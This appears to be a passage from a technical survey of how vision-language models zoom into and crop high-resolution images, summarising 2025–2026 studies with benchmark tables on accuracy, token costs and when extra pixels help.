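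### How a model zooms

*ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. The software shrinks the photograph to a pixel budget and gives it to the model with the question. The model either answers or calls a zoom tool by writing the coordinates of a box. The software then crops that box from the original file, resizes it to fit the same budget and adds it to the conversation. The model can then answer or zoom again.

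*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) calls crop-and-zoom one of the most widely adopted visual tools. In the version it describes, coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 whatever the image's size, so resizing the image doesn't change them.

If the whole photograph has a shrink factor of r, a box covering a fraction f of its width and height has a shrink factor of f × r. For example, fitting a 45-megapixel photograph into one megapixel gives r = 6.7, so an object 110 pixels wide shrinks to 16. If the box is a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the photograph, its shrink factor is about 1.3 and the object is 82 pixels wide. When f is below 1/r, the box fits the pixel budget at full size, and enlarging it adds pixels but no detail.

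Some systems choose the box without extra training. One method uses attention patterns, which Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues found point towards the answer, and another, ZoomEye, searches a tree of crops. DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3 instead learn to zoom through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) notes that most benchmark images have only one region to find, so varied zooming does not help on them.

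### Results on recent models

A model can answer a question about a small detail correctly by guessing from context, since a person holding up a small device is usually holding a phone. Lin, Liu and colleagues therefore built 762 sets of three photographs that are identical except for one small object, such as a phone, a calculator or a TV remote. A model solves a set only if it answers correctly for all three photographs. If its answers don't depend on the object, it has the same probability of giving each answer for every photograph, so its chance of solving the set is at most (1/3)³, or 3.7%.

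The table gives the percentage of sets solved, with the tokens used per set in brackets. The largest view is 16.8 megapixels for the Qwen and ViRA models, 3.8 for Claude and 30.7 for GPT-6-Luna. The two commercial models ran at their highest thinking level.

| Model | Zoom tool | 1-megapixel view | Largest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 2.2 (4,000) | 12.2 (49,000) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 26.2 (22,000) | 34.6 (136,000) |
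| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 3.7 (4,000) | 22.3 (50,000) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 33.3 (32,000) | 48.6 (174,000) |
| ViRA-27B | Yes | 68.4 (60,000) | 71.5 (409,000) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | 59.6 (71,000) | 63.3 (86,000) |
| GPT-6-Luna | Yes | 47.4 (37,000) | 26.6 (723,000) |

Without the tool, neither Qwen model did better than guessing at one megapixel. Zooming in from a small view also used fewer tokens than sending one large image. Qwen3.8-27B solved 26.5% of the sets using 27,000 tokens when it started from half a megapixel and had the tool. With a single 16.8-megapixel view and no tool, it solved 22.3% using 50,000 tokens.

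GPT-6-Luna solved 55.6% of problems with a 4-megapixel limit, but less than half as many at its maximum resolution. The limit applies to every crop as well as the first view, so the model used about ten times as many tokens at the maximum. The extra tokens may have diluted its attention, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

A zoom tool can also lower accuracy. On O3-Bench, whose images typically have about 19 megapixels, Qwen3.5-9B scored 53.3% with one view at its maximum size and 45.2% with the tool. The single view already contained nearly all the detail, so zooming could add little.

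Some models zoom in on the right object and still guess what it is. DeepEyes enlarged the whole TV remote, then wrote that the crop confirmed the object was a smartphone. When Lin, Liu and colleagues gave it the same crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". To discourage such guesses, they trained ViRA with an extra reward for a correct answer when the model also answers correctly on the other versions of the photograph. When they trained the smaller ViRA-9B without this reward, its last zoom was just as likely to cover the object, but the model identified the object less accurately.

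*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites other work in which most of the gain from training with visual tools came from the model itself rather than from the crops. ViRA's results on MMStar are consistent with that finding. Most MMStar images are under one megapixel, so the model receives them at full size, yet training still raised accuracy from 70.7% to 77.1%.

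### Starting with a small image

Other systems are designed mainly to save tokens. *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) halves an image's width and height, which leaves a quarter of the pixels. The model then either answers from this smaller copy or requests the full-size image.

If the model requests the full image for a share q of questions, its average use of visual tokens, compared with always sending the full image, is

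1/4 + q

VisionThink first processes a downsampled image with 25% of the full image's visual tokens, then requests the full image if the smaller one is not enough. It therefore saves visual tokens only if it requests the full image for fewer than 75% of questions. Across nine benchmarks, it used about 51% of the tokens, which implies that it requested the full image for about 26% of questions.

With no penalty for requesting the full image, the model learned during training to request it every time. With a small penalty, it stopped requesting it, because it sometimes guessed correctly from the small, blurry copy. Yang and colleagues solved this by using several attempts at each question to decide which choice to penalise. If fewer than 20% of the correct answers came from the small copy, they penalised answering from it. Otherwise they penalised requesting the full image.

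VisionThink's scores averaged 101.4% of those of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B at full resolution. VisionThink also had extra training, so this doesn't show that using fewer pixels improved accuracy. A version that received similar training but always used full-size images scored higher on seven of nine general benchmarks.

*Look Where It Matters* (Shabtay, Kimhi and colleagues, 2026) introduces AwaRes, which can request any of ten crops of an image: four quarters, four halves, the centre and the whole image. The paper compares AwaRes with other systems built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The average below covers six benchmarks, including V\*, which tests whether a model can find small objects in large photographs.

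| System | Average score | V\* score | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 80.5 | 71.2 | 100% |
| Quarter of the pixels only | 73.4 | 63.2 | 25% |
| VisionThink | 79.2 | 71.7 | 61% |
| AwaRes | 80.3 | 71.2 | 36% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 79.8 | 84.8 | 104% |
| ERGO | 75.0 | 83.8 | 99% |
| DeepEyes | 67.6 | 80.1 | 113% |

AwaRes nearly matched full-image performance on average with about a third of the tokens. On V\*, though, the last three systems scored 9 to 14 points higher. AwaRes can't crop to less than a quarter of the image, so a tiny object still takes up little of the crop.

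VisionThink used 115% of the tokens on ChartQA, which implies that it requested the full image for about nine in ten questions. *AdaptVision* (2025), which starts with a small image and lets the model choose a region to crop, gives an example of why such requests matter. A model that had only the small image read "15" as "75".

Fewer visual tokens don't always make a system much faster. Starting with a smaller image made DeepEyes only 1.2 times as fast and Pixel Reasoner 1.1 times, because most of their running time goes to generating reasoning text. AwaRes makes its request in one short command and averaged 0.61 seconds per question. With software designed for fast serving, it took 0.24 seconds, 31% less than the full-image model.

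### What a zoom adds

Zooming in on an object can restore lost detail, but it also makes the object larger and may remove its surroundings. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers collected 2,753 wrong answers that became correct when the model was also given the relevant region, cropped from the original file. They then tried three simpler fixes on each one: reusing the region's existing tokens, removing its surroundings, or enlarging the region from the shrunken copy without adding detail. They counted a fix as successful only if it corrected the answer and the same treatment of a random region did not.

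With r at about 4, enlarging the shrunken copy was enough to fix between 47% and 73% of these errors, depending on the model and benchmark. Doing the same with a random region fixed 1% to 3%. The next table shows the share of errors that seemed to need new pixels from the original, because none of the other repairs fixed them.

| Test | r about 4 | r about 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V\* (small objects) | 23% | 12% |
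| ZoomBench (fine detail) | 41% | 23% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 50% | 23% |

These shares are upper limits, because enlarging the image more fixed more of the errors. Enlarging objects to 6 to 12 times their width and height in the first view helped, while text stopped improving at about 4 times. Even at the best enlargement, 27% to 35% of the text errors still needed new pixels, compared with 6% to 17% on V\*. This is consistent with the strokes of small print merging when the image shrinks.

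Zooming raised the two Qwen models' accuracy on V\* by 11 to 15 points even when the first view was already at full size and the crop added no new detail. Many errors on small objects that seem to come from lost detail are therefore due to the model's difficulty with things that occupy few tokens.

### What zooming cannot recover

Ge and colleagues gave the models the correct region, but in practice a model has to find it. When they had the models draw their own boxes at r of about 4, the boxes covered the centre of the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. With those boxes, 33% to 78% of the errors that the correct region had fixed were not fixed by any of the repairs, including the crop from the original.

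The ViRA test makes this search easier because its questions include the object's location. If a user asks for the price on a label that has shrunk to two pixels, the first view may not indicate where the label is. The model could inspect every part of the photograph in turn, but that would use at least as many visual tokens as sending the whole image at full size.

Zooming also can't restore detail missing from the original file. In the earlier A4 scan example, a blur 2.5 pixels wide left the strokes of a 10-point "e" with about 15% of their contrast. A blur of 5 pixels would leave less than 0.1%, smaller than one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Rounding would erase the strokes from the file, and a crop would show only a larger smear.

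Shrinking an image averages out most of its noise, and a crop at full resolution brings that noise back. The crop may reveal small letters but make a faint, broad shape harder to see. Experiments that test zooming on blurred or noisy photographs are hard to find, so it is unclear how often this matters.

### Deciding when to zoom

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested whether software could determine from the prepared image alone when a closer look would help. They used 1,280 items, each with an image, a question and one step of reasoning that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to judge as right or wrong. The system could accept the model's first verdict, have it re-examine the same image, have it reason further, or give it a higher-resolution crop. The table shows the average change in the probability the model assigned to the correct verdict, compared with accepting its first verdict.

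| Policy | Change |
|---|---|
| Always look again | +0.002 |
| Always reason further | 0.000 |
| Always supply a crop | −0.021 |
| Best of ten crops for each item | +0.035 |
| Best of the four options for each item | +0.058 |

The last two rows show what a perfect chooser would gain, since they require knowing the results in advance. No rule that used only the prepared image reliably beat stopping. Six rules trained on the measured gains changed the average by between −0.003 and +0.003. Some simpler rules appeared to gain 0.015 to 0.021, but the procedure used measured results to select the action, and a random score gained 0.018 under it.

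One possible reason is that many different originals can produce the same or nearly the same prepared image. Suppose a grey smudge is equally likely to be a word or a patch of gravel, and cropping raises the score by 0.1 for the word but lowers it by 0.1 for the gravel. A perfect chooser would crop only the word and gain 0.05 on average. A rule that receives only the smudge has to treat both cases alike, so it gains nothing on average. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove a general form of this limit, but they don't show that it caused the failures here. The rules may also have missed clues that were present.

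The same photograph may need a crop to answer "What is the number plate?" but not "Is there a car?" Six other rules used the model's internal state after it had read the question and the reasoning step. The best rule gained 0.010, which was not statistically significant after correction for testing six rules.

VisionThink and AwaRes are consistent with these results. They also use the question, and their main achievement is to approach full-resolution accuracy with fewer tokens. The routing experiment had the harder goal of improving on the model's existing verdict.

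A rule for deciding when to fetch new pixels may work better if it is applied after the model has seen an enlarged view of the region. Ge and colleagues first enlarged the region from the shrunken copy, then fetched new pixels only if the model gave its answer a probability below 90%. Among the V\* and ZoomBench errors that zooming could fix, this method still fixed 81% to 98%, and it fetched new pixels in 36% to 68% of cases. The test used the correct regions and left out questions the model had already answered correctly, so the share of cases that need new pixels could be quite different in ordinary use.

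### When fewer pixels help

Sometimes the answer depends on the broad pattern of an image, and fine detail makes it harder to see. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) used an image generator to make 112 scenes, half with a hidden word and half with a hidden figure such as a face or an animal. In one, the light and dark areas of a city scene spell "New York", which a person can read by stepping back or squinting.

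Eleven models found at most 5.4% of the hidden words or figures when asked directly about full-size images, which had sides of roughly 512 to 1,440 pixels. Even when the question named the hidden content, no model recognised more than 10.7%. When the researchers shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models recognised 91% to 100%. LLaVA-1.5 went from 0% to 91% on words and to 98% on figures.

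Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels to 64, a factor of r = 16, removes any pattern that repeats more often than every 32 pixels. Windows, leaves and brickwork disappear, but a letter stroke 100 pixels wide is still about 6 pixels wide, so little remains except the coarse structure that forms the word.

Li and colleagues blame redundant tokens. They counted about 1,000 repeated tokens in the large images and about 10 in the small ones, but a model whose token count varies with image size produces far fewer tokens for a small image anyway. LLaVA-1.5 is a better test because it uses the same number of tokens for every image. Shrinking the image first changed only how much fine detail reached the encoder, so a lower token count can't explain LLaVA-1.5's improvement.

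The exact scores are less certain. If a model failed the direct question, the researchers asked a follow-up that contained the answer, and the scores for shrunken images may include some correct answers to the follow-up. Models agreeing with the prompt can't explain the whole improvement, though, since the same follow-up rarely worked at full size. The range of 32 to 128 pixels came from tests of five models on a single image, and the best size would depend on how large the hidden pattern is.
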